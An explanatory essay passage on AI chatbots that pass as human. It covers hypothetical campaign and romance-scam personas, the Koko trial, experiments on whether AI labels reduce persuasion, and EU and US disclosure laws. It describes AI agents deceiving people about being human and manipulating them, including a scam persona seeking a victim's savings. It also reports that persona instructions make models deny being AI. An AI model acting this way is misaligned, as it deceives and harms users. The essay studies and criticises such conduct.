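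Sarah Buss would object that deception and manipulation usually leave the choice with the target, and that much of both is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. This is a fair point about Martin's vote, because he weighed the arguments and decided. It is less convincing about the conversation, because he agreed to talk to a neighbour and the campaign used that agreement to get him to talk to a machine.

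Still, nobody can consent to every fact about a speaker. A human canvasser might not mention that the campaign pays her or that she hasn't made up her own mind. A reasonable test is whether the fact would have changed the listener's willingness to talk, and whether the speaker hid it for that reason. If Josh Justice is right that a disclaimer would defeat the purpose of a campaign's bot, then campaigns hide the bot because voters care whether they're talking to a machine, and can't defend hiding it by claiming that it doesn't matter.

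However, this test counts some acceptable concealment as wrong. Mary Ann Evans published as George Eliot partly because critics would have judged her novels differently had they known a woman wrote them, and few people think she wronged them. The critics had no good claim to a fact they would have used to judge her unfairly. Martin's refusal to look at an accurate traffic count because a machine had sent it might be a similar prejudice, but his wish to tell only people about his wife's last months is nothing like it. The argument from consent is therefore much stronger for the time and confidences Martin gives than for the information he receives.

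### Counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that AI systems that pass for human damage everyone's trust in one another. He compared them to forged money. Someone who accepts a forged note and spends it without noticing loses nothing, but the forgery damages a system that works only while people take notes without inspecting them. By the same reasoning, Martin's contentment doesn't show that the campaign did nothing wrong. Dennett asked his readers to imagine friends and family testing them with trick questions whenever they tried to talk online. He thought that if something talks sensibly, even experts can hardly resist treating it as a person, and he wanted severe penalties both for making counterfeit people and for passing them on.

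Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, doubts the comparison between counterfeit people and counterfeit money. He argues that forgery mainly threatened rulers, who needed to control the currency they used to pay salaries and collect taxes, and that false money often helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. He also warns that people frightened of deception can overreact with surveillance and suspicion that also damage trust.

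Tim Worstall, a commenter on his post, distinguishes two kinds of forgery. Some forgers made coins from cheap metal, which destroyed confidence in the money. Others used the right metal but struck the coins outside the royal mint, which cost the king his fee. Dana's arguments resemble the second kind of coin, because they are sound but falsely presented as a neighbour's. The royal stamp also helped ordinary people, because it saved them from weighing every coin. Similarly, believing that a neighbour was writing saved Martin from checking every claim, so he checked two and trusted the rest.

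Some philosophers thought Dennett had undercut his own position. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps us predict what it will do, which seems to make it hard to call a fluent chatbot fake. Others replied in the comments on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* that having beliefs doesn't make something a person, and that Dennett was worried about fake people, not fake beliefs. They seem to be right, since Martin is mistaken about Dana whatever goes on inside the model.

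Dennett's prediction that counterfeit people could destroy civilisation goes far beyond any evidence. His smaller claim, that the fakes harm honest people, has some support, since people who try to spot bots often accuse humans of being bots. One text from Dana adds almost nothing to that harm, just as one car adds almost nothing to a city's smog. The argument from trust therefore supports a general rule better than it supports a complaint by Martin.

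### Arguments without an author

The campaign has a good defence for claims that Martin checks, because a sound argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If closing a similar street cut accidents in the next town, that is true whether a volunteer or a program mentions it, and a label might lead Martin to dismiss a figure he ought to take seriously. But a persuasive model can make dozens of claims about a road in one conversation, and few people would check them all. The defence fails altogether for testimony, because "A van nearly hit me there last week" is a reason to close the street only if a van nearly hit someone.

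People also tolerate ghostwriters. Hardly anyone feels deceived when a minister reads out a speech that an aide wrote, because listeners know the custom and the minister adopts the words and has to answer for them. Dana doesn't exist, so she can't answer for her messages. The comparison better suits a real volunteer who sends messages that a model drafted, as happened at Koko.

### The Koko trial

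Koko is a non-profit service where people describe a problem and an anonymous volunteer sends a short message of support. In October 2022 it let volunteers use replies written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and edit them before sending. The trial covered some 30,000 messages, and about 4,000 people received AI-assisted replies. Edwards's *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* quotes co-founder Rob Morris's tweets announcing the results. Morris reported that people rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times halved. But he wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

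If the tweets describe users' reactions, opponents of labels can cite them as evidence that people rejected good support on learning its source, and supporters as evidence that people felt cheated. But Morris then told Gizmodo, in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that the "people" were himself and his team. Recipients had seen a notice all along that the reply was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If that is correct, the trial provides no evidence that users turned against the messages, and the people who rated them highly had seen a label of sorts.

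The notice on Koko's messages was a poor label. Koko's bot had previously suggested simple openings such as "I've been there", according to Graber-Stiehl (2023), and even the volunteers didn't know that GPT-3 was writing the new, fuller replies. Recipients could easily have taken the notice to mean a stock phrase or two, especially as Koko promised "real people who truly get you". Morris maintained that Koko explained the bot at sign-up, but Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that users didn't appear to have been warned. Morris called the feature "opt-in", but only the volunteers seem to have had that choice. Recipients could only skip the message, as he acknowledged in *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). He also had no official data to share, so outsiders can't check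 the ratings.

The messages are more instructive than the ratings. In a demonstration, GPT-3 told someone who was struggling to become a better person, "you're not alone". That is closer to testimony than to argument. It is true if a volunteer read the post and meant the reply, though the average response time was well under a minute, which leaves some doubt about how closely the volunteers read. Learning that a machine wrote the message might take away this sort of comfort, whereas it would not make Dana's traffic figures any less valid.

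People can benefit from a chatbot they know is artificial. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, has a deliberately cartoonish appearance and tells people who ask that it isn't a human therapist, according to Valley News (2026). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports improvements comparable to those from ordinary outpatient therapy. Among people at risk of eating disorders, worries about body image and weight fell by an average of 19%, significantly more than in the control group. Many participants felt that the chatbot cared about them, according to BACP, a British counselling association. People who join a chatbot trial presumably don't mind chatbots, so we can't tell from these results how many others a label would put off. Many people aren't reluctant, though. In a poll cited by KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, about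 three in ten people aged 18 to 29 had asked an AI chatbot for mental or emotional health advice in the past year.

Some people would no doubt choose a slower, clumsier reply from a person over good help from a machine. That is a decision about their own lives, and a service that hides the machine overrides it. An emergency might justify hiding it, if a person in crisis would hang up on a machine and no human was free. Koko had no such excuse, because its volunteers could write replies themselves.

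### When researchers may deceive

Some questions about undisclosed AI are hard to study without hiding the AI from participants. Research ethics generally permits deception if the question matters and can't be answered without it, the risk is low, participants have agreed to be in a study, and the researchers tell them the truth afterwards. Prior consent makes the deception a little like a magic show, where the audience has agreed to be fooled without knowing how. In the WhatsApp study, volunteers were told after a week that one of their partners was an AI. That study comes much closer to meeting these conditions than the Reddit experiment, whose subjects never agreed to take part.

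Debriefing corrects a false belief, but it can't undo what people confided or return the hours they spent, and it may hurt someone who has grown fond of their chat partner. Researchers should count that hurt among the risks when they plan the study. Asking for consent has a drawback too, as the Reddit researchers argued, because it puts people on their guard. One compromise is to ask volunteers to join a series of studies and tell them that some will conceal a fact about the person or program they talk to, so that they know what kind of deception to expect but not when.

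Morris argued that Koko's trial would be exempt from consent requirements because he didn't plan to publish the results. Congress required oversight of some research on people in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Universities and others that take federal money must submit such experiments to review boards, but private bodies like Koko generally don't have to. Morally, though, not publishing makes the trial harder to justify, because the best excuse for deceiving people in research is that others can learn from the results.

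Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) describes another experiment that Koko ran in August and September 2022. When people aged 18 to 25 posted words suggesting a crisis, Koko sent them to a chatbot, which randomly gave them either the usual advice to call a helpline or a one-minute "enhanced" response. They didn't know they were test subjects. The complaint was that Koko hid the experiment, not that it hid the use of a chatbot. Because the participants were at risk of harming themselves, even a full debriefing would not have made the research low-risk.

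## Does telling people that they are talking to an AI protect them?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to protect those who have already worked that out. It probably gives more protection to people who think they are texting a person, though researchers have tested this much less. In the best experiment so far, people became harder to persuade only when they also learned what the AI was trying to achieve.

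### Three versions of one conversation

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran that experiment on 1,500 British adults in late July 2026 for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Each participant rated a policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. They picked 60 policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They also reused that study's most effective instructions, which told the model to argue from facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Every conversation used these instructions, and only the notices on the participant's screen differed.

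One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the label throughout. For the third group, the card and banners also disclosed the chatbot's intent. The card quoted part of the chatbot's instructions. It also stated which position the chatbot would argue for, what kinds of evidence it would use, and that it had been instructed not to mention its aim.

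Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. No group had a neutral chat, so a little of each rise might have happened anyway, but that doesn't affect the comparison between groups.

A study can fail to find a difference between two groups because it is too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test to compare the first two groups. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the groups differed by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. (The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the test makes two checks at the 5% level, one in each direction.) The whole interval lies within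 the limits, so by this test the label was equivalent to no label. The 3.7-point limit was generous, at nearly 30% of the chatbot's effect, but the interval is narrower and makes it unlikely that the label removed more than about a sixth of the persuasion.

About 15% of the people who saw the intent disclosure argued back with something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", twice the share in either of the other groups. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but they weren't detectably angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign, by about a third of a point each on seven-point scales, though their average view of the methods was still slightly favourable. A campaign that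 volunteered this kind of notice would persuade fewer people and look worse, so it has reason not to give one.

The experiment can't show which part of the intent disclosure caused its effect. Learning that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim may have put people off more than learning the aim itself. A campaign could drop that instruction and then truthfully show a milder notice, which might protect people less.

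Greater resistance isn't always a benefit, because people may resist true claims as well as false ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased, even though its position matched the consensus of academic economists.

Disclosing a commercial purpose has worked less well. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of shoppers who chose a promoted book by only about 6 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true reduction of about 12 points. Shoppers had less reason to resist than people whose political opinions were being challenged, since a promoted book may still be a good read. They also may not have taken in the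 warning, since learning the full story afterwards put off warned shoppers about as much as unwarned ones.

### When the label is news

The most important limit of the British experiment is that 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group even remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think participants recognised the chatbot by its polished, fact-heavy messages. People therefore learned almost nothing new from the label, so its failure to protect them isn't evidence of how Martin would react to learning that his friend Elena is software, and that the flower business and the uncle were invented too.

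*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. Without a label, 39% of readers thought a person had written it and 31% thought an AI had. Nearly everyone believed the labels, so the AI label changed what many readers thought about the author, but it didn't detectably change how far the message moved them. The messages shifted opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

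Older readers may be an exception, as they seemed to respond worse to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues tested five reader characteristics and found a difference only for age. That difference barely reached statistical significance, so another study would need to confirm it. The experiment also used single messages on subjects where few readers had strong views. A reader can judge such a message without caring much who wrote it, but this is harder after three weeks of friendly conversation.

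Two further experiments used conversations and told some people, or at least implied, that their partner was human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. GPT-4o, introduced as either an AI or an "expert", then argued against the belief for two rounds. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no detectable difference between the two introductions. However, an "expert" could be a machine, and not everyone in that group assumed their partner was human. In comments at the end, 45% of them clearly took their partner for a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

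*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate deception and found a different result. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with people who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, each time against a conspiracy theory the participant believed. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others were led to think their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers supported this story with delays, spelling mistakes and "office hours". Compared with confidence among people who chatted about the fire service, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points among those who knew about the AI and 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. Claude had the same instructions for both groups, including one to sound human, so the gap probably came from what participants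 were told about their partner.

Ballot and colleagues removed and replaced 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the roughly 180 who remained in that group may have been more trusting. Including the 87 would shrink the advantage of seeming human from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed their minds only as much as the people who saw the AI label, and to about 1.4 if they hadn't changed their minds at all. A study of this size can't distinguish 1.4 points from zero. The direction of the result is fairly robust, but "nearly twice as effective" applies only to people who believed their partner was human.

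It isn't clear why the two experiments disagree. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown more wary of chatbots, especially on health, and their participants did see the AI as less neutral than the supposed human. A more convincing human disguise could also explain part of the difference. Here the label made a chatbot less effective at correcting false beliefs, but it would presumably also weaken one used for worse ends.

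### Staying, believing and complying

The largest reported effect of disclosure comes from telephone sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from human workers or chatbots. Chatbots that didn't disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Calls also became much shorter, and customers were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases still fell after the researchers accounted for hang-ups.

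The calls followed a tight script and predate modern language models. Disclosure put off customers less if they had more experience of AI, so the effect may be smaller now that so many people use chatbots. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a newer field experiment that found a much smaller effect, though on a different outcome. A voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform, and disclosure at the start made them about 11% less likely to respond. The drivers presumably had a reason to listen, because the calls were about work.

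Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot human-like interjections and filler words. This made drivers 5.6% more likely to respond, lengthened conversations by 24.9% and made them 10.1% more likely to say they would accept an order. These speech features still improved outcomes when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. An operator can therefore disclose that an agent is an AI and recover some of the lost responses by making it sound more human.

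*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) comes closer to a private text chat. It tested a chatbot that asked 790 people to donate to charity, with its identity either hidden or disclosed. Disclosure made no overall difference to donations, because people formed their own view of what they were talking to, and that view affected donations. Among people who didn't doubt the identity they were shown, disclosure made a donation less likely.

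| Experiment | What people thought without an AI notice | Outcome | Effect of the AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It was an AI | Opinion | None detected |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Opinions divided | Opinion | None detected |
| Boissin and colleagues | It was an "expert", often taken for human | Belief | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | It was a person | Belief | About 40% less change |
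| *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* | Opinions divided | Donation | None overall |
| Xu and colleagues | Not reported | Responding to a call | About 11% lower |
| Luo and colleagues | Not reported | Purchase | About 80% lower |

These results may differ because the experiments measured different outcomes, namely whether people stayed in a conversation, believed an argument or complied with a request. An argument can be sound whoever makes it, so a label may have little effect on whether someone who has already read the argument believes it. Buying something over the phone depends more on trusting the caller, and the customer can always hang up. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differ in technology, year and country.

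Most of the opinion experiments had little chance of detecting whether a notice makes people leave, because they paid participants to stay, whereas a voter who gets a text from Dana can stop replying at any time. In the British experiment, only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a notice quit before the chat began, and those who continued had to complete two rounds.

Suppose Dana texts 1,000 voters, and the 100 who reply each shift their views by 10 points. The average effect across all 1,000 is 1 point. If an AI notice halves the number of replies but doesn't change how far the remaining people shift, the average falls to 0.5 points. If disclosing the intent to persuade also halves how far they shift, it falls to 0.25. These figures are invented, but they show how a label could protect many people by discouraging replies, even if tests find that it doesn't make the messages less persuasive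 to those who stay.

Elena needs Martin to do what she asks more than she needs him to agree with her. He can check a claim about savings rates, but he would send money to her uncle's trading site largely because he trusts her. Telling him that Elena is an AI would probably help him more than disclosure helped people discussing policy with an obvious chatbot. It might not end the friendship, though, because some people grow attached to companions they know are artificial.

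### When and where to put a notice

Luo and colleagues also varied when customers learned about the chatbot. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, some learned at the start, some after the conversation, some after buying, and some never. Later disclosure reduced the loss of sales, which helps the seller but also means that customers get less protection if they find out after they have made up their minds. A notice in Elena's third week would reach Martin when he already looked forward to her messages, and one after a bank transfer would come too late to prevent it.

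A notice shown only at the start of a chat may also be hundreds of messages back by the time it matters. The warning in Wongbandue's chat with Billie scrolled off the screen within a few texts. The British experiment avoided this problem with a ten-second card and permanent banners, and 98% of people remembered the AI label. Only 79% remembered the longer disclosure of intent, even after a short chat. If that disclosure had no effect on people who forgot it, it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among those who remembered it, compared with 6.7 points across the whole group. A shorter notice that still states the purpose might therefore work better.

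Commercial labels are usually less conspicuous. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from Claude and Character.AI in small type, and suggests that the companies may have kept them unobtrusive so that people who want role-play can stay immersed. People also stop noticing labels they see every day. An ordinary phone call cannot display a label, and a fraudster who builds a model into a messaging account can leave the label out.

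Gausen and colleagues want models to disclose that they are AI whenever someone sincerely asks, though this can't help people who never think to ask. Under this standard, a model could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which the researchers treat as a question about its role, but not to "Are you human?". They considered a fixed phrase such as "AI alert" that would always force an honest answer, and rejected it partly because attackers would know which phrase to train a model to ignore. Current models don't meet the standard. Giving a model a simple persona cut disclosure from almost 100% to under 50% for most of the text models tested. When the instructions also forbade disclosure, adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

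Repeating a notice would keep it visible, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to it. Repetition may also do harm when people already know they are talking to an AI. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could make isolated users of companion chatbots feel more alone. They add that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so a reminder might strengthen the attachment. The paper doesn't test reminders, and its argument applies much less to someone who has been deceived. The first honest notice would tell Martin something he didn't know, and another just before any request for money might help him more than one every morning.

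*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes another option, an interface that marks an AI's manipulative tactics during a chat. Unlike intent disclosure, this wouldn't rely on the operator's honesty, which matters because no fraudster will announce a plan to take someone's savings. But the software would have to detect the tactics, and the filters that Gressel and colleagues tried on romance-baiting almost never detected the fraud.

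### The missing experiment

None of these experiments put a convincingly human AI agent in a private text chat for days, told a random half of the people that it was an AI, and measured who kept replying and who did what it asked. The WhatsApp study by Gressel and colleagues had most of these features, but no group of volunteers knew from the start that one partner was an AI.

A better version would randomly assign people to groups before the first message. One group would talk to the persona with no notice, a second would learn at once that it was an AI, and a third would also learn its purpose. A fourth could learn that it was an AI only after a week, to test whether disclosure still helps once people like their partner. The researchers would record replies, how long people kept talking and whether they agreed to give something up when asked.

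To measure whether a label protects people, a study would also have to count everyone contacted, because the label changes who replies. Suppose an unlabelled agent texts 10,000 people, 100 reply and 10 comply. With a label, 30 reply and 6 comply. Compliance among those who reply has doubled from 10% to 20%, which makes the label look harmful, although four fewer people complied.

An experiment that counts everyone texted has to be large. If 1% of strangers reply, as in the Wisconsin campaign, researchers would need to text about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a notice halves replies. If one in ten of those who reply complies, detecting a halving of compliance would take about 47,000 people per group. A study of volunteers who have agreed to chat could be much smaller, and the volunteers could consent in advance to some deception, but it couldn't measure how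 often strangers reply.

Businesses already run trials with some of these measurements. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a plan to have an AI voice agent call 8,000 customers to arrange appointments, with half of them hearing a sentence about why an AI was calling. The main outcome was whether the customer booked, and they also planned to count unsuccessful calls that ended within a minute. A company or campaign that already texts people through an unlabelled agent could likewise add an honest notice at random, without deceiving anyone new.

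## What does the law require?

Companies that offer chatbots in the European Union must now build them to tell people they are talking to an AI. In the United States, the duty depends on the state and on what the chatbot is for. Hardly any laws require an operator to disclose what it wants a chatbot to achieve, so hiding that purpose mostly falls under older rules against fraud and deception.

### Who has to disclose in Europe

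Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, places the duty on the "provider" of a system intended to interact directly with people. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A shop that builds a chatbot for its own customers is therefore a provider. A "deployer", which only uses a system that somebody else provides, has no duty under Article 50(1).

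This works well if the notice comes built in and users can't remove it, but many chatbots follow whatever instructions their users write. Suppose a furniture shop rents a ready-made sales agent, names it Sam and tells it never to admit that it is software. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, whoever deploys the system, so it should have designed Sam to ignore that instruction. The shop hasn't broken Article 50(1), though it may well have broken consumer law. If it had retrained the agent and put it into use under its own brand, it would have become a provider.

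The duty covers complete systems, not the language models inside them. Elena's operator turned a model into an agent, so the operator is the most natural candidate for provider. The duty to disclose that Elena is an AI would then fall on the person who concealed it. The Commission only encourages model developers to add transparency measures of their own.

The interaction also has to be direct. It doesn't matter who writes first, so Elena's wrong-number text counts. But the rule doesn't cover a person who reads an AI-written reply and sends it as their own. That excludes the scam workers who paste victims' messages into ChatGPT, and probably the real people on the dating apps who chose between three drafts. To keep this gap small, the Commission says that a provider can't escape the duty just because a human could have stepped in, and that a service mixing human and AI replies must disclose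 the AI ones unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. It is unclear how carefully someone must read a message for that to count, which matters for a worker who approves hundreds an hour.

In its guidelines, the Commission says an AI agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The second disclosure would have helped Henry Shevlin, who couldn't tell who had set up the agent that wrote to him. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the agent should disclose itself whenever an interaction is reasonably likely. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and Article 50(1) of the Act mentions only disclosing that the other party is an AI. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for.

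### What counts as a notice

A provider does not have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission reads this exception narrowly, as applying only when there is almost no doubt. People may know that chatbots exist without recognising one when it writes to them. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use qualifies for the exception, but an ordinary helpdesk chatbot does not. A provider also cannot rely on the exception for a system open to the general public, including children, older people or people with cognitive disabilities.

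In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, nearly everyone recognised the chatbot without a label. A company that offered the same chatbot to the public would still have to label it. The rule exists for people like Thongbue Wongbandue, who believed what the chatbot Billie told him, even if the label may seem pointless for most users.

The notice must be clear and appear no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough. The text that introduced its sender to Wisconsin voters as "a virtual assistant" would probably have failed this standard in Europe. Article 50 separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text. Providers of systems already on the market in August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Software can look for such a mark, but Martin can't see it, so it doesn't replace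 the notice.

The Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases. It expects reminders in riskier cases, such as when people are vulnerable, seek financial advice or may grow attached to an AI companion. A system should also disclose that it is AI if someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. Wongbandue asked repeatedly and was clearly confused. If he had lived in the EU under these rules, Billie's claim to be real would probably have breached them, even with "AI" in small type beside the chatbot's name.

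The Act exempts AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The Commission gives the example of a test of whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. The exemption might also cover a study like the Reddit experiment, although research ethics and data-protection law would still apply. Police can use an undercover AI agent without disclosing that it is AI if a law authorises it for investigating crime, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must identify itself as AI.

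EU consumer law also requires sellers to disclose a product's essential characteristics before the customer is bound by a contract. The Commission considers that AI may be one of those characteristics for a companion app or a subscription chatbot. A dating app that sold Europeans coins for writing to AI personas, while advertising itself as entirely human, would have trouble showing that it had complied.

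A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A chatbot start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion risks up to €30 million. Anyone can complain to the responsible national authority. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Commission's own AI Office is responsible instead when one company provides both the model and the chatbot, or when the chatbot is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office could be responsible for Meta's characters on either ground.

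No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 50 in its first four months. This is unsurprising because investigations take time and some countries were late in setting up the bodies that conduct them. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, acknowledged such delays.

### When hiding the purpose is illegal

Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation, is the closest the AI Act comes to a rule on concealed purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. First, someone must market an AI system, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, the techniques must have the purpose or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their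 ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a choice they otherwise wouldn't have made. Fourth, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

Elena meets all four once Martin is likely to send money. Her identity is false, he would keep his savings if he knew the truth, and losing them would be a serious financial harm. The Commission considers how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the victim is. It gives the example of a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

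The case of Dana, the invented campaign volunteer, does not meet the last condition, significant harm. Martin voted for reasons that were true and doesn't regret his vote, so it is hard to say he was significantly harmed. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues instructed to argue quietly about basic income would probably not meet the condition either, for the same reason. A company that did this to millions of people before an election would be a harder case, because the Commission also considers the scale of the harm and its wider effects on society. Ordinary persuasion remains lawful, as does much hidden persuasion that does little harm.

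The ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. The Commission includes systems that learn manipulative behavior in training, and it mentions companion apps that make users emotionally dependent and may drive them to suicide. A provider is in a better position if it took reasonable precautions or couldn't have foreseen the cause of the harm. A company whose internal rules let companion chatbots claim to be human and propose meetings would struggle to argue either. Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't guarantee that a system falls outside the ban, since a chatbot can seriously harm people who know it is artificial.

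European law comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent for political advertising. Under Regulation 2024/900, political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor. If the sponsor uses personal data to target people, it must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, and they propose it as a model for rules that would. A paid campaign text may still count as an advertisement, because the regulation's definition covers messages spread by any means. In that case Martin would learn who was paying for Dana and perhaps why he was targeted, but not what instructions the model was following.

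### The American state laws

California's bot law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, was the first of its kind in the country, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the operator also intends to knowingly deceive the person "about the content of the communication" in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the section.

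Dana's operator certainly means to mislead Martin about what she is and to win his vote, but her claims about Harris Street are true. Unless a court treats "I'm a volunteer" as part of the content, the campaign arguably doesn't meet the middle requirement and so has done nothing illegal under this law. A chatbot that befriends people without selling anything or seeking votes falls outside the law. Schwartz (2019) expected bots that provide a public service to be largely unaffected for the same reason.

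It is also doubtful whether the law covers an ordinary text message. The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025), a bill to revise the bot law, defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, including social networks. A message on a dating app fits that definition better than a text to Martin's phone number. The bill would also have added a definition of generative AI, but a committee shelved the bill in August 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025). The original law seems to have produced no notable case in more than seven years.

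Other states have since written simpler rules. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Utah, Colorado and Maine, along with California, as states that have passed or amended chatbot disclosure laws. *Chatbot laws*, by Eichen and Leong, counts 11 states with some kind of consumer chatbot law as of June 2026. The main laws differ in what triggers the duty to disclose.

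| Law | What it requires | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California bot law (SB 1001) | No deceptive secret bots for sales or votes | July 2019 |
| Utah | A business's AI must identify itself if a customer clearly asks | May 2024 |
| Maine | A business must give notice if a reasonable customer could take its chatbot for a human | September 2025 |
| New York | AI companions must give notice at the start and every three hours in long chats | November 2025 |
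| California SB 243 | AI companions must give notice if a reasonable user could take them for human | January 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI may not pose as a licensed mental health professional | July 2026 |
| Oregon and Washington | AI companions must disclose that they aren't human | January 2027 |
| Idaho and Nebraska | Safety duties for conversational AI | July 2027 |

Sam, the furniture shop's AI agent, would violate Maine's law by not disclosing that it is an AI, even if everything it said about the furniture were accurate. Utah's law would require Sam to disclose this only if a customer asked.

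Most of the statutes passed in 2026 deal with companion chatbots, especially their use by children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes California's SB 243, which combines disclosure with help for users who express suicidal thoughts, as the model for Oregon's and Washington's laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that Washington, like New York, requires a reminder every three hours during extended conversations. Oregon's law has stronger enforcement. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that individuals can sue for $1,000 per violation, without waiting for officials to act.

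Elena behaves like a companion chatbot. She keeps up a relationship over many conversations and meets Martin's need for company. But these laws are aimed at services that people sign up to, and nobody offers Elena as a service. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that Washington's rules on manipulation restrict chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors or asking them for gifts and purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. Romance scammers use the same tactics, but these rules don't protect Martin because he is an adult.

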